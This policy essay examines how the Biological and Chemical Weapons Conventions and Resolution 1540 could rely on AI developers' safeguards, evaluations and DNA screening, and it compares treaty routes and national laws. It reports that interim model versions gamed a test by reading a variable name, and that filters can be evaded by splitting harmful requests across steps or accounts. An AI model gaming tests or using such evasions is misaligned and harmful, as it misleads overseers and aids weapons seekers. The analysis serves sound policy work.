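# Linking arms control treaties to AI developers' safeguards against biological and chemical weapons

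## Treaties that bind states and safeguards that companies run

Most of the world's states gave up biological and chemical weapons by joining the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993. Neither treaty contains a rule on artificial intelligence. The companies that build the most capable AI models test each model for knowledge that could help someone make these weapons, and they block requests for that help. Under several proposals, a government would meet part of its treaty duty through these company controls. Anyone drafting or judging such an arrangement needs to know what treaties and companies can each do alone.

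### The two conventions

The BWC came into force in 1975 and has close to 190 members, including the United States, China and Russia. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire a biological agent or toxin for which they have no peaceful purpose. A vaccine laboratory may therefore keep a virus that would be illegal in a weapons plant. The ban covers pathogens designed on a computer as well as those found in nature. The CWC, in force since 1997, has 193 members and applies much the same test of purpose to toxic chemicals and the ingredients used to make them. Both treaties cover toxins, which are poisons that living things make.

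The CWC and the BWC differ most in how compliance is checked. CWC members declare their relevant chemicals and plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose inspectors visit both military sites and ordinary chemical factories. By 2023 they had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. The BWC has no inspectorate, only a support office in Geneva with a handful of staff, and negotiations to give it a verification system collapsed in 2001. Its members have agreed to send one another yearly reports on their laboratories and laws, called confidence-building measures (CBMs), but many do not submit them. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where five states hold a veto.

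Both conventions bind states, so a private person who makes nerve agent breaks only the national law that implements the treaty, if his state has passed one. *Artificial intelligence* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that people who work on biological risk still cite the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995 and killed 13 people. Security Council Resolution 1540 of April 2004 requires every state, whether or not it has joined the conventions, to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from such non-state actors through national laws and controls on related materials. The resolution has no inspectors, and states report on their own compliance to a committee of the Council.

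Diplomats use the term "national implementation" for the laws and controls by which a state carries out a treaty at home. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, include codes of conduct and good practices in it, along with legislation and regulation. This definition is broad enough that a state could plausibly include a company's controls.

### What a developer does about weapons

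A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the company's flagship model in September, describes the usual chain of decisions in some detail.

OpenAI bases its two capability thresholds on who might misuse the model. Each threshold is a level of tested ability at which stronger safeguards are required. The High threshold concerns a novice seeking a known pathogen, and the Critical threshold concerns an expert seeking a novel one. To determine whether a model has reached either threshold, the company runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model could materially help someone make a weapon.

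Running the real experiment would be unethical, so the tests are proxies. In one, the model is given laboratory measurements for about half of a set of mutations in a well-studied human protein and must predict the rest. Out of a perfect score of 1, Astra scored 0.40, and a "helpful-only" version, without the trained refusals that might hide its ability, scored 0.35. OpenAI set 0.60 as the threshold that would indicate Critical ability, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, though it concedes that such thresholds are hard to set. Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests for the Critical level. The tests also need monitoring for flaws. OpenAI retired an older one after it noticed that some interim versions of the model had inferred how many answers were correct from the name of a variable in the test software.

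What the company concludes from the tests decides which safeguards it switches on. A message from an ordinary user then meets several layers:

- **Refusals.** OpenAI has trained the model itself to decline help with high-risk biological and chemical work.
- **Filters.** A fast classifier scans conversations for sensitive topics and passes what it flags to a slower monitoring model, which compares the answer with a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.
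- **Account checks.** Accounts that set off enough alarms go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI may then restrict the account, suspend it or ban it.
- **Vetted access.** Research organisations that pass a check of their identity and purpose can obtain some answers that the filters withhold from everyone else. The monitoring stays on.

Developers check accounts because a single message can be misleading. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, lists a weakness for each kind of safeguard. It notes that a user can get past filters by breaking a harmful request into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts.

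How well the layers appear to work depends largely on who tests them. On OpenAI's own test of severe biological prompts, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe responses. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested a version with safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones. The two tests used different prompts and scoring rules, so both figures can be right. But a government that read only OpenAI's figure would be less worried than one that read both.

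The last step matters most for treaty purposes. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership determines that the safeguards are sufficient for launch. No public authority takes part. The procedure has not changed much since. OpenAI released two successor models in November 2026, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's own determination that both meet the High threshold for biology and chemistry.

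### Where each falls short

Treaties have a wider reach than any company. They cover nearly every state, they remain in force when leaders change, and a state that breaks one wrongs all the others. They are also very slow. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) decide by consensus, so one objection can block a measure, and they review the treaty at a conference about every five years, with the next due in 2027. A working group has spent four years preparing recommendations for that conference in seven areas, from verification to finance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the group had five negotiating days left after its August 2026 session. Delegates had made their clearest progress on a proposed mechanism for reviewing science and technology, the obvious place to take up AI, but were still working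 out how often it should report.

By comparison, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a flaw in a company's safeguards that an outside tester found and the company repaired in under three weeks. SecureBio received access to the unreleased model on 26 October. With the outer filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about ways around DNA screening, although earlier models at the same stage had tended to refuse them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in the test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw was in only one of several layers.

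A company that is free to tighten its safeguards within a week can loosen them just as quickly. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rates biological and chemical risk on its own scale, with levels named CB-1 and CB-2, and its *Risk Report* (2026) includes an updated threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic needed nobody's agreement to make this update, which may well be an improvement. OpenAI's record is more worrying. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI rated its GPT-5 model high-risk in the summer of 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, although employees kept finding problematic answers. Hundreds of users had reportedly asked for help with poisons or biological weapons, and some had received step-by-step guides. OpenAI suspended the accounts but told no authority, as no law required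 it to do so.

A developer's safeguards do not bind a state either, even when the evidence points to one. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the company had found about 35 distinct research efforts of some concern over 30 days. One scientist wanted help with a grant application for work that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape the immune system. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic saw signs that the work was for a military research body. The company could not always tell weapons work from vaccine work, so it blocked requests and banned the accounts without first settling the question. It did not publicly name the institution or the country.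 The scientist may have lost a tool for innocent work. But if the work was not innocent, a BWC member may have breached the treaty, and the only sanction that followed was the loss of a Claude account. Anthropic writes in the report that developers gain a view of threats "that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack", but the conventions have no channel for sharing that view with their members.

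A developer also cannot close the gap left by other developers' models that lack safeguards. Capable models are getting cheaper to train, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that safeguards on one company's model may become obsolete once someone else offers a similar model without them. Refusals are weakest in open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. For these cases, the Forum points to controls outside the model, in supply chains and in the physical world.

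### Hybrid designs

In a hybrid design, a state carries out a treaty duty partly through safeguards that AI developers or DNA suppliers run. Cooperation between a state and companies is not enough on its own. For example, Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab would become part of a hybrid design if Britain counted its work towards a duty under the BWC and had to answer to other members for it.

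The proposals fall into three groups. In *evaluation designs*, a government recognises the tests that developers already run as part of its national implementation of a treaty, or makes those tests compulsory. In *code designs*, the rules stay in a voluntary code of conduct for developers, but a treaty body endorses the code, which gives it authority without making it legally binding. *Screening designs* apply to companies that make DNA to order from sequences that laboratories send them. In synthesis screening, the company checks the sequence and the customer for signs of danger before filling the order. Under a screening design, states agree on one standard for these checks.

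A hypothetical case shows where the treaties and the safeguards would each take effect. A man with some laboratory training and a grudge lives in a state that belongs to the BWC. He opens an account with an AI company and asks for help recreating a dangerous virus.

Suppose a man asks an AI model for help making a biological or chemical weapon. Under an evaluation design, his government has already required the developer to test the model and add safeguards that match the results. Because the filters that stop him are required by law, the company must keep them even if it comes under pressure to refuse less. The model declines, the monitor flags the conversation, and a reviewer closes the account. Today the matter can end there, and the man can try a competitor while the record stays in the company's files.

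Under a code design, the reviewer would have further instructions, which might include preserving the record, alerting a named office in the national government and warning other developers. These instructions would apply only if the company had signed the code. The code would also do nothing about the model that the man downloads next, which runs on his own computer and has no account to close.

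Someone trying to make a biological weapon eventually needs material and orders DNA. The supplier sees the sequence and the customer, but not the customer's conversations with an AI model. Under a screening scheme, the supplier must check both the sequence and the customer, refuse the order if either looks suspicious, and report it. Countries need a common standard because the customer can otherwise order from a country where suppliers do not screen.

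Companies can withhold help and materials, but only the state can investigate and prosecute the man, and report to its treaty partners that its controls work. If he is a government scientist acting on his ministry's orders, however, the state that requires the developer to test and the supplier to screen is itself the offender. A foreign developer or supplier may still refuse him, but this doesn't help the other treaty members unless someone outside his country learns of the refusal. Drafters should check every hybrid design against the case where the state is the offender.

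Most proposals concern biology. Some cover chemistry, and developers such as OpenAI already treat the two as a single category of risk, but the CWC leaves a smaller gap to fill because it already has inspectors and lists of controlled chemicals. Nuclear and cyber misuse fit these treaties less well, because nuclear weapons depend on material that the International Atomic Energy Agency already tracks under separate agreements, and no treaty bans cyber weapons.

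## Choosing the treaty duty to build on

A government that wants to count developer safeguards as treaty compliance must first say which duty they fulfil. The candidates are Articles III and IV of the BWC, Article VII of the CWC, and paragraphs 2 and 3 of Resolution 1540. For biology, Article IV is the best basis because it obliges each member to prevent anyone under its authority from acquiring biological weapons. However, it leaves the choice of measures to each government, so a government can start supervising AI developers under it immediately, but it is very hard to show that a government that chooses not to is in breach.

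Four questions help in comparing the duties: whom each one binds, what conduct it covers, whether the state must prevent that conduct or only outlaw it, and who decides whether the state has done enough.

### What each text requires

Article III of the BWC limits the help that a member state itself may give to others. A member may not transfer biological weapons, or the agents for them, "to any recipient whatsoever". It also may not assist, encourage or induce others to make them, but this part of the article names only states, groups of states and international organisations. A government that gave a terrorist a vial of such an agent would clearly break Article III, but one that gave him only advice could argue that it had not.

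Members have since interpreted Article III more broadly. The BWC Seventh Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011) reprints the declaration they adopted at their 2006 review conference. In it, they took the article to cover recipients inside a country as well as abroad, and called for export controls to limit transfers to permitted purposes. This adds some prevention to what is otherwise a duty to refrain.

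Article IV requires each member to take whatever measures are necessary to "prohibit and prevent" anyone from developing, making, acquiring or keeping biological weapons on its territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. Only the state owes this duty, but it covers anyone's conduct. A criminal law is enough to "prohibit" these acts, but the state must do more to "prevent" them. The 2006 declaration gives the example of securing agents in laboratories and in transport against unauthorized access.

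Nobody is responsible for deciding whether a BWC member has done enough, though members can consult one another or complain to the Security Council. Zakaria and Naik (2025), in *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, propose creating a body to make this judgment. Members would agree on a list of requirements, which could include risk assessments of biological design tools. The body would grade each state on a sliding scale instead of passing or failing it, and states could appeal against their grades. The scheme would suit a hybrid design, since a government could submit developers' tests as part of its evidence.

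Article VII of the CWC is more exact. According to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, each member must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids states to do, and must pass criminal law to that effect. That law must also cover the member's citizens abroad, but need not cover its companies there. Article I forbids states to help "anyone" make chemical weapons, so a CWC member must outlaw private advice to an individual who wants to make them. Article III of the BWC does not mention such advice.

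Article VII is less clear about whether it also requires prevention, because it doesn't use the word. It says a member must "not permit" banned activity in any place under its control. Sims (2003), in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that this is as strict as the BWC's "prevent", since it requires a state to be active. A government could answer that a "place under its control" means something narrower, such as its own bases and laboratories. Article VI is a safer foundation. It requires members to "ensure" that toxic chemicals serve only permitted purposes. Sims stresses that this applies to every toxic chemical, including those on none of the convention's lists, so it would cover a new nerve agent invented by an AI model.

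CWC members must also tell the OPCW what laws they have passed. The OPCW's checklist, *Chemical Weapons Convention National implementing legislation*, lists each act a national law must forbid, with the corresponding treaty article. The OPCW's lawyers can point out gaps in a member's law, which no one does for the BWC, but only the member can fill them.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* binds every UN member. Paragraph 2 requires states to pass and enforce laws against non-state actors who make or acquire biological or chemical weapons, and against anyone who assists them. Paragraph 3 requires domestic controls "to prevent the proliferation" of the weapons, including controls over "related materials". A note to the resolution defines these as materials, equipment and technology that could serve to design, make or use the weapons, provided that a multilateral treaty or arrangement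 covers them or a state has put them on its own control list.

That definition gives a drafter an option that the treaties do not. It includes technology, and a single government can bring an AI model within its own duty by listing it. Technology that is on no list is not covered. In practice, many governments take their lists from the Australia Group, a club of exporting countries, and Smith and colleagues report that transfers of controlled biological software and technology are growing. The Council committee that collects national reports has no power to rule that a state has failed to comply. Paragraph 5 also rules out reading the resolution in a way that alters members' duties under the BWC or CWC, so nobody can use it to change Article IV.

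### Three AI systems

Suppose three AI systems could each help someone make a weapon: a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, a general-purpose model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, and a biological AI model that proposes gene or protein sequences.

A chatbot's developer can monitor it and switch it off, but how well Article IV applies depends on where the user lives. If he lives in the developer's home state, the article covers what he is trying to do, and the government may order the company to stop helping him. If he lives elsewhere, the article fits badly, because the home state must prevent weapons from being made under its own jurisdiction, and he is under another state's. His own state has the duty to stop him but no control over the company. Drafters can easily miss this problem, which affects most users of any American or Chinese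 model.

Article III partly fills the gap because it covers help that crosses borders. Anthropic suspected one scientist of working on chikungunya for a military research body. If the developer's home government had known of help to such a user and let it continue, other BWC members could have asked whether the government was assisting a state. The government could have replied that a company gave the help. The rule for chemical weapons is clearer on paper, because national law must forbid the company to assist anyone. But criminal law usually punishes only those who help knowingly, and a developer that filters requests can say that it did not know. Resolution 1540 would apply if the chatbot's answers counted as listed technology. Detailed know-how for producing a listed pathogen might count if it went to a user abroad.

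If a developer publishes a model's weights, all the treaty duties have little effect after release. Before release, the home state can require tests or forbid publication as an Article IV measure. Afterwards there is no service to supervise, and each state can only police its own users. Resolution 1540 also loses most of its effect, because export controls modelled on the Australia Group's exempt information in the public domain. A state that relied only on export controls would therefore have less power over a model as its developer shared it more widely.

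A sequence produced by the biological AI model is not yet an agent, so Article III's ban on transfers probably does not apply. But designing a pathogen with no peaceful purpose is arguably part of "development", which Article IV covers, and if the design is for a toxin, the CWC applies too. Resolution 1540 also fits this model better than the chatbot, because a control list must describe an item closely enough for an exporter to recognise it, and a model trained on viral sequences is easier to describe than one trained on most of the internet.

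Timing is also a problem, though. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), release decisions determine whether anyone can enforce safeguards on biological AI later, and users can defeat attempts to lock the weights. The paper also notes that developers have no standard capability thresholds. A government that wanted to act before release would have to set its own thresholds.

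### Whether "prevent" already covers AI developers

Some of these gaps would matter less if states already had a duty to supervise AI developers. The argument that they do starts from the verbs "prohibit" and "prevent" in Article IV. If a criminal law were enough, "prevent" would add nothing to "prohibit", and lawyers try to read a treaty so that every word has an effect. Which measures are "necessary" then depends on the threat. In 2006 members reaffirmed that the ban applies to all developments in the life sciences and other relevant fields of science. On this reading, once a model gives real uplift, meaning that people get materially further with it than without it, a state must ensure that weapon makers do not get that help. For a hosted model, the developer is the obvious party to withhold that help.

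Alexanian, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, make a similar argument for made-to-order DNA. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty's words have their ordinary meaning in light of its purpose, and the BWC's stated purpose is to "exclude completely" the use of biological agents as weapons. They add that the meaning of very general terms can expand as technology changes. Article I uses very general terms, covering agents "whatever their origin or method of production". They conclude that states must control synthetic DNA and should do so by having suppliers screen orders. Extending this argument to AI takes a further step, because ordered DNA can become part of the banned agent and advice cannot.

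A court ruling on the Genocide Convention suggests when a duty to prevent begins. In its 2007 judgment on Bosnia, the International Court of Justice held that a state must use all means reasonably available to prevent genocide, from the moment it learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. If the same rule applied to the BWC, a developer's public finding that its model had reached a high-risk threshold would give the home government notice of such a risk. The Court said it was not setting a rule for every treaty with a duty to prevent, so the ruling applies to the BWC only by analogy.

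Article IV can arguably support rules on AI developers' safeguards, even though Articles III and IV name only agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery, not software or advice. Chatbots do not count as "equipment", because Article I limits that term to equipment designed to use the agents for hostile purposes. But Article IV's list covers what a state must keep people from making or acquiring, not what the state may regulate to prevent this. Laboratory security is not on the list either, yet members agreed in 2006 that it belongs under Article IV.

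The objection about means is harder to answer. Each member takes the measures that are necessary "in accordance with its constitutional processes". A government may decide that criminal law, locked laboratories and DNA screening are enough without supervising AI developers. It can also point out that members agreed in 2006 not to use Article III to restrict transfers of scientific knowledge for peaceful purposes. Supporters can reply that being free to choose the means does not allow a government to do nothing about a known route to a weapon. That is true, but no reading of "necessary" will produce a capability threshold, a test protocol or a deadline.

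The argument therefore gives a government that already wants to supervise developers a good justification for doing so, but it is a weak basis for accusing an unwilling government of breaching its duty. Some lawyers look for a wider duty. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines what general international law requires of states in regulating AI, and describes a gap in the literature on AI as an existential risk. The weapons treaties offer a firmer legal basis for a drafter who needs to cover only biological and chemical weapons.

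### Ways to make the link explicit

Members could end the argument by agreeing on an answer. Under the Vienna Convention, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of later agreements between its parties about what it means. BWC members have used review conferences this way on a bigger matter than AI, the *use* of biological weapons, which Article I does not expressly forbid. Iran proposed an amendment in the 1990s to add the word "use", but members instead declared that use is "effectively" a violation of Article I, and they repeated this in 2006.

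An understanding on AI could be just as short. It could read, "The Conference agrees that Articles III and IV require measures to keep AI systems from materially helping anyone, in any country, to develop or acquire the agents and toxins described in Article I." Citing both articles would cover users who live abroad. Thresholds and tests would stay in national law, which governments can change more quickly.

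A verb such as "declare" or "agree" is much better evidence than "call upon" or "recognise" that members meant to settle what the treaty means. In the 2006 text, members "declare" what the BWC covers, but they only "call upon" one another to pass penal laws and only "recognise the importance" of codes of conduct. However carefully it is worded, an understanding can only widen the reading of a duty already in the treaty. It could not create an inspectorate or bind a company directly.

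The other routes differ mainly in the votes they need and the states they bind. The BWC had 190 members after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, so a majority is now 96 members.

| Route | What it needs | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding at the 2027 BWC review conference | Consensus | All BWC members, as a reading of an existing duty |
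| Decision by the CWC's annual conference | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of members voting | CWC members, though a contested vote is weak evidence of what the treaty means |
| Security Council resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | Every UN member |
| Amendment to the BWC | Acceptance by a majority of members | Only members that accept it |
| Protocol or new treaty | Agreement among the negotiators, then ratification | Only states that join |

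Review conferences are the natural place for members to agree on an understanding, but the record is discouraging. CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) reports that on the last day of the 2022 conference, the president announced that the whole article-by-article review had been dropped for lack of consensus. The articles on consultation and complaints had divided members since Russia made allegations about US-funded laboratories in Ukraine. As a result, the last agreed reading of Article IV dates from 2016.

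Members still adopted a separate set of decisions in 2022. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) quotes one of them, which was to develop a mechanism for reviewing science and technology. Drafters would do well to put a sentence on AI among such decisions, where a dispute over another article is less likely to block it. They should also be ready in 2027. CBW Events reports that members still disagree about whether their annual meetings may take substantive decisions. If only review conferences may, the next chance after 2027 will come in about 2032.

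Several experts have already proposed something similar. Alexanian and colleagues want BWC members to recognise explicitly that DNA screening is consistent with their obligations, which is the nearest model for an understanding on AI. In *Panelists' Recommendations*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), Geoffrey Otim proposes a "BWC-aligned" safety framework for AI tools that design biological sequences, with common rules on filters, tiered access and audits. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that an expert dialogue in London in April 2026 made a broader recommendation, that states recognise AI-enabled biological misuse as a common threat and commit to preventing it. A government would have to put any of these proposals to the conference.

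A decision would be easier to pass under the CWC because its members can vote, so one objector cannot block it. Kiyaei and Roul (2025), in *Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, urged members to speed up work on norms for AI in chemistry. They would have some work to build on, since the OPCW has had a working group of 15 experts on AI since January 2025. However, outvoted members would no doubt say that the decision did not change the treaty they had signed.

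The Security Council can act faster than any treaty conference. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* traces the resolution to a speech by President George W. Bush in 2003. The United States circulated a draft to the other four permanent members that December, and they debated it for months before the elected members saw it. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) contrasts this pace with slow treaty-making, but adds that the resolution's effect depends on whether states carry it out.

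A new resolution could add certain AI models to the definition of related materials, so that each state would not have to decide whether to list them. So far the Council has been much vaguer. Alexanian and colleagues cite resolutions from 2016 and 2022 that call on states to take account of rapid advances in science and technology. A resolution naming AI would need the United States, China and Russia at least not to veto it, and most of the states bound by it would have had no vote.

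Amending the BWC would take longer and might not tighten governments' duty to prevent biological weapons. NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025) proposes widening the definition of a biological weapon to include both organisms that destroy infrastructure and attacks on cyber-biological systems. This would extend the ban to new kinds of harm but leave governments as free as before to decide how to prevent them.

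A protocol could spell out testing duties in detail and create a body to check them. The BWC's current working group has a mandate to consider legally binding measures, and Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks a legal instrument with enforceable compliance measures would be the best outcome. He also explains why the last attempt is a poor guide: the United States rejected the negotiations in 2001, some non-aligned states had objected to how the chairman's draft came about, and the reasoning behind some of the compromises in the drafts no longer holds. A new treaty among willing states would avoid the BWC's consensus rule. But it would not bind the states that stayed out, and those are most likely to be the ones whose developers or weapons programmes worry the others.

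An understanding in 2027 is the best of these options for biology, since it needs no ratification and would apply to all members at once. If it fails, governments can still act on their own under Article IV and list biological AI models under Resolution 1540.

### Where national law is missing

Every route in the table depends on national law, because none of these treaties binds a company or a user directly. The early record of the CWC shows how far national law can lag behind a treaty. Sims found that by February 2003, nearly six years after the convention came into force, 82 members had told the OPCW how they had implemented it, and 68 had not. Only 42 members, or 28%, had laws that covered all the key areas. Of 86 states that answered an OPCW questionnaire, 11 had no law to enforce any of the convention's basic prohibitions.

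Many more members have passed laws since, so these figures are out of date. CWC members must report their laws, so a drafter can ask the OPCW for its latest count. The BWC is harder to assess because in 2006 its members only "encouraged" one another to report what they had done under Article IV. A count based on voluntary reports can miss both states that have laws and states that have none.

Missing laws weaken some hybrid designs more than others. Testing and safeguards depend on the law of the state where the developer is based. Only a few states have frontier developers, so a few good laws could cover most of the leading hosted models. Prosecution depends on the law where the user lives, which could be anywhere. If a developer reports a user to a state that has never made it a crime to develop a biological weapon, the police may have no offence to investigate. DNA suppliers and sites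 that host downloadable models can also move to a country without rules.

Even when a state has passed a law, the law may not cover its own officials. When Britain was drafting its Chemical Weapons Act of 1996, campaigners pressed for a clause to close that gap, and Section 37 now applies the Act equally to people in the public service of the Crown. Australian and Canadian laws already bound the Crown. A law that requires AI developers to block weapons work should have a similar clause, so that a ministry cannot order a developer to switch off its safeguards for a government laboratory. The clause would give the developer a legal ground for refusing, though it would not stop a government determined to cheat, because that government also controls the prosecutors.

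## Turning developer evaluations into a national duty

A government that relies on Article IV of the BWC has to write its own thresholds, tests and deadlines for AI developers, because the treaty contains none. It must decide which models the rule covers, which tests developers run, who runs them, what follows from a given result, and who is told. The evidence so far supports a law that requires testing and lets the government delay a release, but not one that depends on a single measured number.

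Several governments have already made these choices for other reasons. None of the European, Californian, New York or Chinese rules compared below cites a weapons treaty as its basis. The EU, for example, based its AI Act on its powers over the single market and data protection. A BWC member could still report such a law as national implementation, because Article IV concerns what a measure does, not what its preamble cites. But nobody drafted these laws with the treaty in mind, and they leave gaps in implementing it.

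### Recognising, requiring or approving

A government can simply *recognise* a company's own tests. This costs little money and can start at once. The American testing agreements come close to this approach. Since 2024 a centre in the US Commerce Department, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is looser still. Six companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce the promise. If a company stops running its tests, a government that only recognises them has nothing to show other treaty members.

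A government can instead require tests by law, as the EU does. California and New York mainly require companies to publish their testing plans and results, and Illinois has passed a law on frontier developers. The company still decides whether to release the model, but it breaks the law if it skips the required steps.

Under *approval*, the government decides whether a model may be released. China's system comes closest. A provider must file with the internet regulator before it offers a generative AI service to the public, and the regulator can refuse the filing. Approval best fits the word "prevent" in Article IV, but it makes the government answerable for each model it approves and requires officials who can judge a model in the days or weeks before a launch.

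| Instrument | Models covered | Tests | Who runs them | What a result can trigger | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | General-purpose models, presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 training operations | Must cover chemical and biological misuse | Developer, plus outside evaluators with exceptions | Stronger safeguards; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model | The EU's AI Office |
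| California's SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties fall on firms with over $500 million in revenue | Developer's choice | Developer, which must disclose the role of outsiders | Whatever the developer's own framework provides | The public and a state emergency office |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Developer's choice | Developer | Much as in California | The public and a state office |
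| US testing agreements | Models of companies that sign | Agreed between the two sides | Government scientists | Nothing binding | The company and the government |
| China's filing rules | Generative AI services for the public in mainland China | Mainly forbidden content | Provider or a hired assessor | The regulator can withhold the filing | Provincial and national internet regulators |

Relying on American state laws poses another problem, because the treaty duty falls on the federal government, which may not want to use them to meet it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify state AI laws that conflict with national policy and challenge them in court. The federal government could hardly cite California's law to other BWC members if it were also asking a court to strike that law down.

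### Which models the rule covers

Both the EU and California decide which models to cover mainly by the amount of computation used in training. This measure is easy to check and catches the large chatbots, but it misses most biological AI models, which need far less computation. The EU's rules for general-purpose models would probably not cover such specialised tools anyway. To address this gap, President Biden's 2023 executive order set a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges a gap in its own coverage, stating in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

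A lower threshold for biological models would not be enough, because people can use them together with general models. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) reports that, in initial tests, AI agents can already choose among several biological tools and operate them. Such an agent could let an untrained user benefit from software written for specialists. A developer that tests only the chatbot and a laboratory that tests only the tool might both report a low risk. The law should therefore require developers to test a general model with the biological tools its users can easily obtain.

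The definition of harm also limits what a rule covers. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risk as a material contribution to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to very large financial losses. The BWC has no such minimum. Suppose a man extracts ricin, a plant toxin, with a chatbot's help and kills five colleagues. He has done what Article IV obliges his government to prevent, but the risk of such a crime falls outside California's definition. A government can sensibly reserve its most expensive tests for mass-casualty weapons, but it should then tell its treaty partners that other measures cover smaller attacks.

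### What the tests can show

Most developers test models with questions or computer tasks and infer from the scores how much the model would help a person in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public check on that inference, a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. In one group, 77 people had the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, each person worked without guidance on laboratory tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

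Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is too small to be meaningful, and two more successes in the AI group would have reversed it. The AI group did better on some other measures. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

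Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model that they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI help multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with plausible values from 0.74, a modest hindrance, to 2.62, a substantial gain. A very large effect from those models on those tasks is therefore unlikely. In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, one of the trial's co-authors writes that the result surprised most experts and led several to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

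Results are very different for tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a range of 2.63 to 6.87. The tasks came from eight sets of questions and computer exercises relevant to biosecurity. On one set, which tested troubleshooting of virology experiments, leading experts averaged 22% and novices with AI help 28%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored 55% to 61% without a human, so the novices were not getting as much from the models as they could have.

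The laboratory result is partly due to novices struggling with work that people learn by hand. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But in the DNA task, the models also frequently suggested incorrect sequences and reagents, and the novices could not tell. A later analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. These errors make the trial less reassuring about today's models, because a better model may well make fewer mistakes about which DNA fragment to order, even if it doesn't improve anyone's manual skills.

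No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory found no clear effect, but it had only ten participants. The newer evidence comes from planning exercises. In Anthropic's 2026 trial for its Claude Mythos Preview model, 33 biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those who could use a model scored 0.64 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, though graders judged none of the plans fully workable. This suggests that models help experts too, at least with planning, but nobody has published a trial of whether they help experts in the laboratory.

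### Why one number cannot be the threshold

A law that required stronger safeguards once a model doubled a novice's chance of success would be hard to apply, as the trial by Hong and colleagues shows.

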